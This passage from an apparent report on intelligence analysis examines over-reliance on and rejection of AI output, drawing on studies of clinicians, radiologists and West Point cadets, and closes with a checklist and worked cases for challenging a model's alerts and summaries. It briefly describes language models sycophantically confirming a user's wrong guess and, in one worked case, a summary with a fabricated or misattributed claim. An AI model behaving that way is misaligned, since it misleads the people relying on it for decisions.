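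The trust people report can also differ from how they act. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that people may accept a wrong recommendation because it looks plausible, saves effort or is hard to check. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, distinguishes between a system's trustworthiness, people's trust in it and their behaviour.

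This makes surveys of trust a weak guide for an agency. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 per cent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent of Americans. These figures might help to predict which country's soldiers will adopt AI more readily, but they cannot show which soldiers will notice when it is wrong.

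### Why people accept too much

Over-reliance leads to errors of commission, such as passing on a false alert, and errors of omission, such as missing an attack in a district the analyst never looked at because the model raised no alert there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have found both kinds of error in aviation and in monitoring tasks, with automated systems that did not use AI.

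Errors of omission are harder to notice because nothing appears on the screen. The invented warning model in the previous section misses one attack in ten, and an analyst who reads only its alerts won't see those it misses. Software can make this worse by hiding the underlying data. Dorton and Stanley (2024), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, quote a user whose new version of a tool no longer displayed the raw data. Users had relied on small signals in that data to see where the AI was missing something.

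Workload also affects how much analysts defer. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and explained automation bias as a problem of how people divide their attention. An analyst with six other tasks checks whatever seems most likely to be wrong, and a tool that worked yesterday seems reliable. This is often a sensible way to save time, but it fails when the tool is wrong about something important. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. If analysts behave the same way, they will defer most to what Ellison calls AI-generated output, which they could not have produced themselves.

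A long run of correct output gives people a reason to stop checking. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, and accuracy on those cases collapsed:

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
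|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had good reason to trust the tool at first. It was right on the first ten images, and a tool that is wrong 30 per cent of the time, as this one was afterwards, would manage that only about 3 per cent of the time. The researchers had planned this run to mislead them. Because every radiologist saw it, the experiment cannot show how much of the collapse the run caused. It does show that experience helps, but even very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong.

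The evidence on fluent text is less direct. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that a language model's assured style increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this. Researchers have studied explanations more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether correct or not. People relied less on wrong answers when the text cited sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. An explanation therefore seems to help when it gives the reader something to check.

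People also accept output that confirms what they already believe. Ellison warned that analysts look less closely at a result they expected, and a language model can produce such a result on request. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes how a clinician who types a wrong first guess into the question may steer the model towards the same diagnosis, then take its confident answer as confirmation. The researchers suggest this could happen, but did not observe it in working clinicians. An analyst who asks "What suggests that this exercise is cover for an invasion?" runs the same risk, because the answer will contain reasons for thinking so and may leave out the reasons against.

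### Experiments with language models

Physicians make more mistakes when a language model gives them wrong advice, even if they have studied its weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for those whose advice had no errors.

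Part of the gap may reflect a missed benefit from good advice rather than harm from automation bias. The physicians with flawed recommendations followed some bad advice, but they also lacked good advice on three cases where their colleagues had it. The trial had no group working without AI, so the two effects cannot be separated.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, either without AI or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice. Neither a single diagnosis nor a ranked list of five produced a statistically significant improvement.

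When the top diagnosis in the ranked list was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. With the other two formats, they repeated the model's mistake in 25 to 31 per cent of cases. A ranked list looks much like the alternative hypotheses that ODNI asks analysts to consider, so an analyst might take it as a sign of careful work. But the comparison between formats is weak, because the top diagnosis was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases and the step-by-step answer in only four. Spitzer and colleagues also counted every match with the model as following it, even when the radiologist would have made the same mistake alone.

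Physicians do better when the screen shows which advice is doubtful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted errors in three. Some physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The size of the benefit is uncertain, but the result fits the example of Ben, who needed to know which drafts to doubt.

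Experiments that plant errors in a model's output may exaggerate how much people defer to models at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where the researchers could hardly tell notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help apart from other physicians' notes. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the physicians were not copying the chatbot, but the notes would look the same if the physicians had ignored it.

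### Why people reject good advice

Relying on a model too little can also lead to worse judgements. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnoses. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the study had 50 physicians, and the median score was 76 per cent for those with the model and 74 per cent for those without it. On its own, the model scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians who had the model must have missed much of the help it could have given, either because they dismissed good answers or did not know what to ask.

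In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made a first diagnosis from an image and then saw the software's. They disagreed with it 499 times, then accepted its diagnosis in 395 of those cases and rejected it in 104. They were right in 96 per cent of the cases where they accepted it, but in only 32 per cent of those where they rejected it. The software was very accurate on these images, and rejecting a less accurate tool as often would have done less harm.

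A visible error is one obvious reason to reject a model, and false alarms are a common cause of disuse. Most of the invented warning model's alerts are false even when it works as designed. An analyst who has read that it "catches 90 per cent of attacks" but doesn't know about base rates will probably decide it is broken.

Analysts can give too much weight to a single mistake. If a tool has been right 95 times out of 100 and the next output is wrong, its record falls from 95 per cent to about 94. An analyst who gives up the tool then is probably reacting to how memorable the mistake was. Giving up the tool is justified only if the mistake reveals a general fault, such as an outdated map that affects all its outputs.

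When users can't see how a tool works, they have trouble telling an isolated mistake from a general fault. For *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper interviewed people with experience of intelligence work and asked each to recall an event that made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool. Their early results cover nine stories from naval intelligence, four about gaining trust and five about losing it. The user's ability to understand what the tool was doing was a factor in eight of the nine, including all five losses. Errors or false alarms were a factor in three of the losses. In one story, a ship's captain could not tell whether it was safe to override a tool's navigation advice because he did not know how the tool had produced it.

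Users who understood a tool did not always trust it with everything. One signals intelligence collector learned that his software was good at pointing out signals worth a look but bad at classifying them. He kept using it to find signals and discounted its classifications, which is close to appropriate reliance. Some analysts still trusted a tool even when it was wrong, because they understood why it had made the mistake.

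The evidence that people reject models to protect their professional standing is mostly indirect. Dorton and Harper list fear of losing one's job among the factors in earlier research, but do not report it in any of their nine stories. In the study of ear diseases, when doctors disagreed with the software, professors accepted its diagnosis 66 per cent of the time, junior residents 80 per cent and senior residents 84 per cent. The professors may have accepted it less often out of pride, or because their expertise gave them more reason to trust their first opinion. Even so, 15 of their 26 rejections were wrong.

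*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that examiners disregarded correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16 per cent of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer when the software agreed with it. The researchers attribute such changes to algorithm aversion, though ordinary second thoughts would produce the same pattern. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that people with negative attitudes to AI agreed with it less often, but none of the studies it covers had measured whether those attitudes made people's decisions worse.

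Personal accountability can lead an analyst to dismiss a model or to defer to it. Pfaff (2023), in *Trusting AI*, points out that people may be unable to explain an opaque system's output, which makes it hard to hold them accountable for it. An analyst who has to defend a judgement to a minister may well prefer a weaker argument that he can explain. But he would also have to explain overriding a model that turned out to be right, so deferring may feel safer. Most of the German trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* insisted that the decision remained theirs, yet three admitted that a model's output had nearly swayed them.

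News of another system's failure should affect an analyst's trust in a model only if the two systems have something in common. A scandal over a chatbot's invented court cases is relevant to a summary from the same language model, but much less so to a conflict forecast that a different team built from casualty records. It is unclear how often such news makes analysts trust a model less. In Dorton and Harper's interviews, a tool's reputation was a factor in half of the stories about gaining trust and in none about losing it, but with nine stories that difference could easily be chance.

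### How colleagues change an analyst's trust

Analysts work in teams, and their colleagues' dealings with a system affect how far they trust it. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 30 incidents that 29 intelligence professionals from the US military and intelligence agencies had described in interviews like those above. He looked for cases in which other people's behaviour towards the AI changed the participant's trust, beyond simply recommending it or criticising it, and found 27:

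| When | What affected the participant's trust | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Whether users or experts had helped to design the system | 10 |
| Before use | How well other people had labelled or entered its data | 7 |
| During use | Whether people who were not using the AI confirmed its output | 4 |
| During use | Colleagues who could not recognise its errors | 2 |
| During use | A technical expert close at hand | 1 |
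| After use | Colleagues who misused its output, or used it in unclear ways | 2 |
| After use | No way to report problems to the developers | 1 |

Some of these are good reasons to trust or distrust a system. One participant distrusted a model because he knew that the analysts who labelled its training data could not enter "I don't know". A model trained on forced guesses may well be unreliable, so his distrust was reasonable. Confirmation from another intelligence unit is also useful if that unit did not rely on the same reports. In *Trustable AI*, one analyst trusted a tool before using it because he trusted the team that already did. This is a weaker reason, because the team may have tested the tool thoroughly, but its members may also have relied only on their trust in one another.

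In another incident, one person's automation bias contributed to another's distrust. The participant's team needed a month or more to reach an answer, while an AI tool produced a number much sooner. By the time the analysts reported a range that differed from the tool's number, their readers had already "latched on to the AI output". The analysts then had to tell these readers to admit the mistake to their own bosses. Training the analysts alone would not have prevented this, because it was their readers who relied too much on the tool.

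Dorton notes that some of his results may concern how well a system suits its task rather than trust, and that badly labelled data may be a sign of poor performance. Participants chose which events to describe from memory, so the counts do not show how common each influence is. The interviews also recorded changes in trust but did not independently measure the systems' accuracy, so they cannot show which changes brought a user closer to appropriate reliance.

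### The aircraft carrier and the USS Vincennes

In one incident that Dorton and Harper recount, a junior sailor on an American aircraft carrier training off Virginia reported a dangerous aircraft to the officer in charge of the ship's defence. The officer nearly called the crew to battle stations before realising that no such aircraft could be there. The sailor had made an error of commission because he did not know that the software automatically gave each contact the most dangerous identity it could not rule out. Afterwards the officer distrusted the sailor, the sailor's supervisor and their whole section, and they needed almost half the deployment to regain his trust.

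Dorton and Harper cite the cruiser USS Vincennes as an example of how such a mistake could have ended. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The case has served as an example both of a crew trusting its Aegis combat system too much and of a crew disregarding what the system showed.

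The US Navy's investigation fits neither version well. The system's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported it descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. The system was right on this point, so the case is a poor example of automation bias. It is also a doubtful example of algorithm aversion, which would require the crew to have seen the correct altitude and rejected it because it came from a machine. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data. The captain then acted on the crew's reports.

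## Whether knowledge of statistics and AI improves judgement

Suppose the invented warning model flags a district. An analyst who knows statistics can work out that such an alert is right about 15 per cent of the time. An analyst who knows about AI will ask whether last month's ceasefire has made the training data out of date. A specialist on the country may realise that the trucks that triggered the alert bring in the harvest every October. Few analysts know all of this, so agencies need to find out which kinds of knowledge make people better at judging a model's output.

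Most of the research compares people who already know more with people who know less. The two groups usually differ in other ways too, such as age, schooling or how hard they try in an experiment, and any of these could explain a difference in their judgement.

### Knowledge of AI among the public

The largest comparison concerns knowledge of AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each one belonged to their own country or an enemy. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. In each of the ten test rounds, they had only seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft.

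After answering, participants usually received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could switch to the other answer. The researchers described this adviser as extensively tested and trained for the task in some rounds, and as still being tested in others. They also decided at random whether the advice would be right.

Horowitz and Kahn then gave each participant a score from 0 to 1 on an "AI background index" with three parts. The table shows how likely people were to switch after advice from an AI, according to the researchers' statistical models:

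| Part of the index | Weight | What it measures | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 2/5 | How much people have heard or read about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 2/5 | Programming, and using applications that they recognise as AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 1/5 | Two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Whole index | | | 20% | 25% | 16% |

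Horowitz and Kahn interpret this curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about something to overestimate their knowledge. On their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot are more balanced.

It is less clear how much knowledge counts as "a little". In the plain averages, switching was most common at an index score of about 0.2, close to the average participant's 0.23. The statistical model, which also takes account of age, education, country and other factors, puts the peak much higher. Its coefficients are 1.289 on the index and −1.547 on the index squared, so the peak is at 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. These coefficients also reproduce the percentages in the table's last row. One reason for the gap may be that the model allows only a symmetrical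 curve, while the plain averages rise quickly, then fall and level off.

The location of the peak matters for training because, if it is at 0.42, nearly all participants were on the rising part of the curve, where more background goes with more switching. About three-quarters scored below 0.31. The figure of 16 per cent for a score of 1 is hypothetical, because the highest score in the sample was 0.86. At that score the model gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background.

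The curve is also limited evidence of over-reliance because it counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. A rise from 20 to 25 per cent could mean that people followed more bad advice, more good advice or both. A separate analysis looked at people who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among those with little AI background, about half of the switches corrected a mistake and half replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent corrected a mistake. If that result holds, knowing more about AI helped people who were poor at the task to choose which advice to follow.

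### Knowing about AI and claiming to know

Most of the index is based on self-reports. The largest rise in switching, from 19 to 29 per cent, came with familiarity, which is entirely self-reported. Switching rose by only three points with quiz scores. The later fall in the quiz curve is based on very few people, since only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both questions correctly. The claim that "a little knowledge increases over-reliance" therefore somewhat overstates these results. They show more clearly that people who have heard a fair amount about AI are more willing to change their answers when an AI disagrees with them.

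Later research gives more reason to distinguish what people know about AI from what they say they know. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, report that self-reported and objective measures of AI literacy do not match. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they used a language model during a science task nor how well they did on the task.

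*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) tested how well people could judge AI-generated video. Participants who reported more AI literacy did better, but they also overestimated their ability by more. For each additional standard deviation of self-reported literacy, overconfidence was 0.26 to 0.48 standard deviations higher on the study's three measures. Part of this link may be circular, because people who rate their own AI literacy highly probably also rate their ability to spot fake videos highly.

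An agency that selects analysts for AI work by asking them how well they understand AI may therefore get people who are somewhat better at the work and considerably more confident. A short test with right and wrong answers would be a safer way to choose.

### West Point cadets and the public

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To measure the two biases, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves:

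| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first row looks low because about half of the advice was right, and nobody could be misled in those rounds. The second row is more useful because it shows what people did when the AI was wrong. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The estimate for cadets is fairly uncertain, but its 95 per cent confidence interval (4.4 to 12.1 per cent) does not overlap with the public's (15.0 to 21.3 per cent).

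The researchers treat the third row as algorithm aversion. Because the two groups hardly differ on it, they conclude that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. This is doubtful, because the row seems to include people who had no reason to switch. If a cadet correctly answered "enemy" and the AI then gave the same answer, he kept his answer and was apparently counted as rejecting right advice. The paper describes a filter for advice that contradicted the first answer, but the table doesn't seem to apply it, judging by the number of rounds. Each person had five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so 236 cadets would have had about 524 rounds with advice before any filtering, close to the 516 in the table.

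This could hide a real difference. Suppose each group received correct advice 100 times and switched to it 10 times. Cadets had answered 77 per cent of the practice rounds correctly and the public 52 per cent. If each group did as well in the test as in practice, the cadets would have started with 23 wrong answers and the public with 48, and each group would have corrected 10. Both groups would show 90 "rejections", although the cadets would have corrected about twice the share of their wrong answers. The published figures don't show whether this happened. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

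Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser, AI or human, was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

These rates seem to conflict with the paper's tables, in which cadets switched in 14 per cent of the rounds with advice and the public in 23 per cent. The researchers most likely divided the switches in each condition by all the rounds with advice, including those in the other condition. That would explain why the public's rates for AI and human advice, 12.1 and 11.1 per cent, add up to the 23 per cent in the table. The cadets' rates for tested and untested advisers, 8.5 and 4.6 per cent, add up to about 13, which is close to 14. If so, cadets actually switched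 about 17 per cent of the time for a tested adviser and 9 per cent for an untested one, though the ratio between the two stays the same.

The researchers take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to rely more on a system that has passed more tests. In this experiment, however, the researchers had set the advice to be right or wrong at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets could not have known this. An analyst who accepts a supplier's assurance about testing without seeing the error rates could be misled in the same way.

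### Whether education made the difference

All West Point cadets learn about military technology and the responsible use of AI. The researchers suggest that this helps explain the results, though they say they cannot prove it. The researchers also place the cadets closer to the balanced end of Horowitz and Kahn's curve. The cadets' average AI background score was 0.41, against 0.25 for the public.

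The cadets' average of 0.41 is well past 0.2, where the plain averages were highest, but not past the fitted peak of 0.42. The researchers also changed the index between the two studies, giving its three parts equal weight and adding a science or engineering degree to the experience part. With the old weights, the cadets' averages of 0.38 for experience, 0.32 for familiarity and 0.53 for knowledge would combine to about 0.39.

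The fitted curve predicts that people who score 0.39 will switch slightly more often than people who score 0.25 (about 25 per cent against 24). The cadets switched much less often than the public, so the curve does not explain their behaviour. The West Point study's own regression is consistent with this. Being a cadet still predicted fewer errors after the researchers controlled for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, and none of these other factors had a detectable effect.

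The index may not measure what improves judgement. One quiz question covers, among other things, whether machine learning is a type of AI. The other is about the types of AI, and its correct answer is supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Only 14 per cent of the cadets answered both correctly, but someone could do so without having heard of a base rate or thought about what data a model was trained on. West Point may teach useful habits that these questions do not measure, or the cadets may have done better for reasons unrelated to their education.

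The cadets may have switched less often because they were better at the task. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, while those who got none right and received AI advice switched more than 25 per cent of the time. The cadets got a little over one more practice round in five right than the other group. At the survey's rate, that lead would explain only about two of the nine percentage points between the groups' switching rates, so skill is probably not the only reason.

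Effort may matter more. The public scored 52 per cent in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, even though there was no time limit and participants received feedback after each round. Some may have misunderstood the task or clicked through it. Anyone who answers carelessly will sometimes switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and the researchers will count this as automation bias. The cadets may have taken more care because the director of their course had asked them to take part and offered a small amount of extra credit.

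The two surveys were also three years apart. The public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot and seen it make things up. The researchers argue that the gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology. But they accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores reflect greater exposure to AI since 2022. That exposure could have made young people more careful whether or not they attended West Point.

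Differences between the West Point cadets and the public may partly reflect things other than education. The academy selects its students, and 45 per cent of the cadets invited to take part completed the survey. The cadets all attended an American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries. Comparing first-year with final-year cadets in the same month would be a better test of education, and comparing similar cadets before and after a particular course would be better still.

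Even if education did make the difference, the cadets' task differed from an analyst's. They matched one picture to a guide in a few seconds, and each picture had a definite answer. An analyst reviewing a draft judgement about a coup has no such guide. The result is encouraging for training junior officers who will work with targeting software, but it is much weaker evidence about people who write assessments.

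### Statistical skill among analysts

Statistical knowledge should help most when a model produces alerts or probabilities. People can use tests throughout a career without acquiring this knowledge. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, describes an earlier study in which 100 physicians answered a question about breast cancer screening. The base rate was 1 per cent, and the test detected 80 per cent of cancers with a false-alarm rate of 9.6 per cent, so a woman with a positive result had a nearly 8 per cent chance of having cancer. Ninety-five of the physicians gave answers roughly ten times too high.

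Mandel gave 43 trainees at the Canadian Forces School of Military Intelligence eight problems about a stranger who belongs to one of two equally large groups, A or B. In one problem, the stranger has a trait shared by 42 per cent of Group A and 2 per cent of Group B. The chance that he belongs to Group A is 42 ÷ (42 + 2), or about 95 per cent, which leaves about 5 per cent for Group B. Someone who confuses the chance of the trait given the group with the chance of the group given the trait will answer 42 and 2 per cent. Those answers must be wrong, because they add up to only 44 per cent and the stranger has to belong to one group or the other.

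Before Mandel taught them anything, the trainees' two answers added up to 91 per cent on average, and to 83 per cent on the problems where this confusion makes the total too low. Ignoring the base rate cannot explain this, because the groups were the same size. Nearly half of the trainees also chose, at least once, the group they had just rated as less likely.

Mandel compared trainees on junior, intermediate and senior courses and found no significant relationship between course level and the size of their errors. With only 43 people, he could have missed a modest benefit of seniority, but the result gives agencies little reason to assume that analysts learn probability through experience. He also writes that few analysts, if any, are trained to revise a probability when new evidence arrives.

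*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* reports a similar problem among 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. They estimated the probability of each of two rival hypotheses, and 92 per cent of them gave probabilities that did not consistently add up to 100 per cent. The average error was about 15 percentage points. This time most people's totals were too high, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the task.

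The Dutch participants averaged 2.3 out of 3 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Participants in a similar experiment at a British university averaged only 0.5, yet their probabilities were off by about 18 points, hardly worse than the Dutch group's 15. Within the Dutch group, people who scored higher on the puzzles did not give more consistent probabilities either. An agency that recruits clever, careful people will therefore still have to check whether they can reason well about probabilities.

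The same participants were better at evaluating evidence. About two-thirds weighed evidence for and against both hypotheses instead of looking only for support, and 83 per cent changed their conclusion when the credibility of the evidence changed. Analysts who are weak at statistics may therefore be good at other parts of sound judgement.

Neither study tested whether analysts who are better with numbers handle a model's output better. Research on the general population provides some indirect evidence that they do. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* (2014) cites findings that people with low numeracy, meaning a poor ability to understand and use numbers, estimate risks less accurately, are more likely to ignore sample size, and are more easily swayed by how a choice is worded. But the paper found only two studies on whether numeracy makes people's probabilities more consistent with one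 another, and these reached different conclusions.

### Expertise in the subject

Knowing a lot about international affairs does not make people good at judging how sure they should be. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 probability estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials attending defence colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States. The officials estimated the chances that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time.

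All 19 groups of officials were overconfident. They may well have known more facts than the 775 members of the public who took one of the surveys, but they were overconfident to about the same degree. The officials also tended to believe false statements more than they doubted true ones. An analyst with this tendency might be too ready to accept a model's alert, though the study did not involve AI.

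These were quick survey answers, whereas an agency's finished judgements go through research and review. The same article summarises three studies of real intelligence forecasts. A Canadian team's 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East were too cautious. In US National Intelligence Estimates on nuclear proliferation, 199 judgements were overconfident at first but later improved. Another 99 American forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Slow, collective work may correct much of the overconfidence, or even replace it with too much caution. But an analyst who has ten minutes to accept or reject an alert works more like the officials in the survey.

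Experts can also trust a model too little. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that professionals who make forecasts regularly relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. According to NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), a summary of a talk by Logg, these professionals worked in national security. This is more direct evidence about people like analysts than the West Point study, which concerns the opposite error.

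Overconfidence in one's skill may be part of the reason. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. This complicates Horowitz and Kahn's account, in which overconfidence leads people to rely on AI too much. Both could be right if the effect depends on what people overestimate. People who overestimate their understanding of AI may follow it too readily, while those who overestimate their knowledge of the subject, such as Sudan, may ignore a useful forecast.

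Expertise helps people catch errors, as it did for the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. An agency that has its most senior specialists check a model can therefore expect them to catch more of its mistakes, but it should also count how often they overrule the model when it is right.

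## How to challenge a model's output

An analyst who doubts a model's output needs a way to check whether the doubt is justified, and analysts already have one for human reporting. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, interviewed six experienced British defence analysts about a task they remembered well. Four described testing their hypotheses by defending them against colleagues, and four kept an audit trail from their judgements back to the original reports. The foreword to *AI and Strategic Decision Making* (2024), from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), argues that bias, robustness and the checking of sources matter just as much with AI.

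An analyst can challenge a model's output by questioning the people who run the model, reading the sources behind the output, and having someone rerun the model with different inputs. The analyst can't ask the model how it got its information, the way a case officer might ask an agent.

### Eight questions

1. What question does the output answer? Write down the event, place and period it covers, and compare them with what the decision-maker asked.
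2. What data did the model learn from, and does today's case resemble them? Look for anything that has changed since, such as a ceasefire or a new sensor.
3. How often is the model wrong on cases like this one? Ask for counts of right and wrong outputs, at the current threshold.
4. What would change the output? Have somebody alter or remove a doubtful input and run the model again.
5. Which sources stand behind it? Open the ones on which the judgement depends.
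6. Which other explanations fit the same evidence? For each one, name something that the analyst would expect to see if it were true and not otherwise.
7. Is the corroboration independent? Trace each supporting item back to its origin.
8. Should the analyst accept, adjust or reject the output? Record the decision and the reason in terms that somebody can check later.

The first three take only minutes if the developers have documented the model, and they may settle the matter. If the model covers a different event from the one the minister asked about, its error rate hardly matters.

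The list holds a model to ODNI's rules on sources, assumptions and alternative hypotheses. It is a structured analytic technique, a set procedure meant to expose weak reasoning, and only a trial could show whether it makes analysts more accurate.

### One flagged district

Suppose it is October, a month after the ceasefire, and the invented warning model flags a farming district for the coming week. A commander wants to know whether to send an aid convoy through the district on Thursday.

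The alert covers any rebel attack in the district during the week, but the convoy will spend only two hours on one road. Even a correct alert would leave much of the commander's question unanswered, so the analyst makes a note to find out about that road separately.

The model was trained on data from a year of fighting that ended with the ceasefire, so the 15 per cent chance that an alert is right is probably too high now. Four weeks of records since the ceasefire are too few to estimate by how much.

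The analyst then asks about similar cases. Last October, 40 of the model's alerts were for farming districts, and attacks followed three of them (7.5 per cent). This suggests the model does worse at harvest time. But with so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 per cent, so the true rate could still be the usual 15 per cent.

The team that runs the model reports that the number of trucks on the roads had the largest effect on this alert. When the team enters September's count instead, the score falls below the threshold. The alert therefore depends on the truck count, and the analyst needs to know what the trucks are doing there.

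Detection software has counted trucks in a single satellite image. The analyst confirms the image's date and location and checks that the vehicles are trucks. They could be carrying grain or rebel supplies. Grain trucks should travel by day between the farms and the mill, while rebel supplies are more likely to move at night and avoid army checkpoints. A specialist on the country remembers similar traffic every October, and a second image shows the trucks queuing outside the mill. This evidence fits the grain harvest much better than a rebel supply run, though rebels could still hide weapons under the grain.

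A partner agency's model has also flagged the district, but it counts trucks in the same image, so its alert adds almost no new evidence. Intercepted radio traffic is normal, but this is only weak reassurance because the rebels may be using couriers.

The analyst puts the chance of an attack at about 3 per cent, which is "almost no chance" on ODNI's scale. That is still well above the 0.1 per cent chance for an unflagged district, because the harvest explanation could be wrong.

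An analyst who sets aside a model's alert should record the model's version, score and threshold, their own estimate, and their reason for departing from the model. They should also record what would change their mind, such as trucks moving at night. The commander should learn that the model raised an alert and why the analyst set it aside. If the analyst deleted the alert, nobody could later count how often such decisions were right.

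### One summary with a wrong citation

In the second case, a language model has summarised 40 reports about an army gathering at a neighbour's border. One sentence, which cites Report 17, reads "Field hospitals near the border have received blood." Blood is one of the few signs that distinguish an invasion from an exercise, so the minister's view of the whole summary may depend on this sentence. The analyst opens Report 17 and finds that it is about the purchase of refrigerated trucks.

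The wrong citation does not prove that the sentence is false. The model may have attached the wrong number to a true statement, merged two reports or made the statement up. The analyst searches all 40 reports for the word "blood" and finds two mentions. In Report 23, a source heard from a nurse that her hospital was expecting a delivery of blood. Report 31, from a partner service, contains the same nurse's remark in different words. The claim therefore has one second-hand source, who described a delivery that had not yet arrived.

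The analyst replaces the sentence with "One second-hand source reports that a field hospital near the border was expecting blood." This is a much weaker indication than the original, and a minister might act differently on it.

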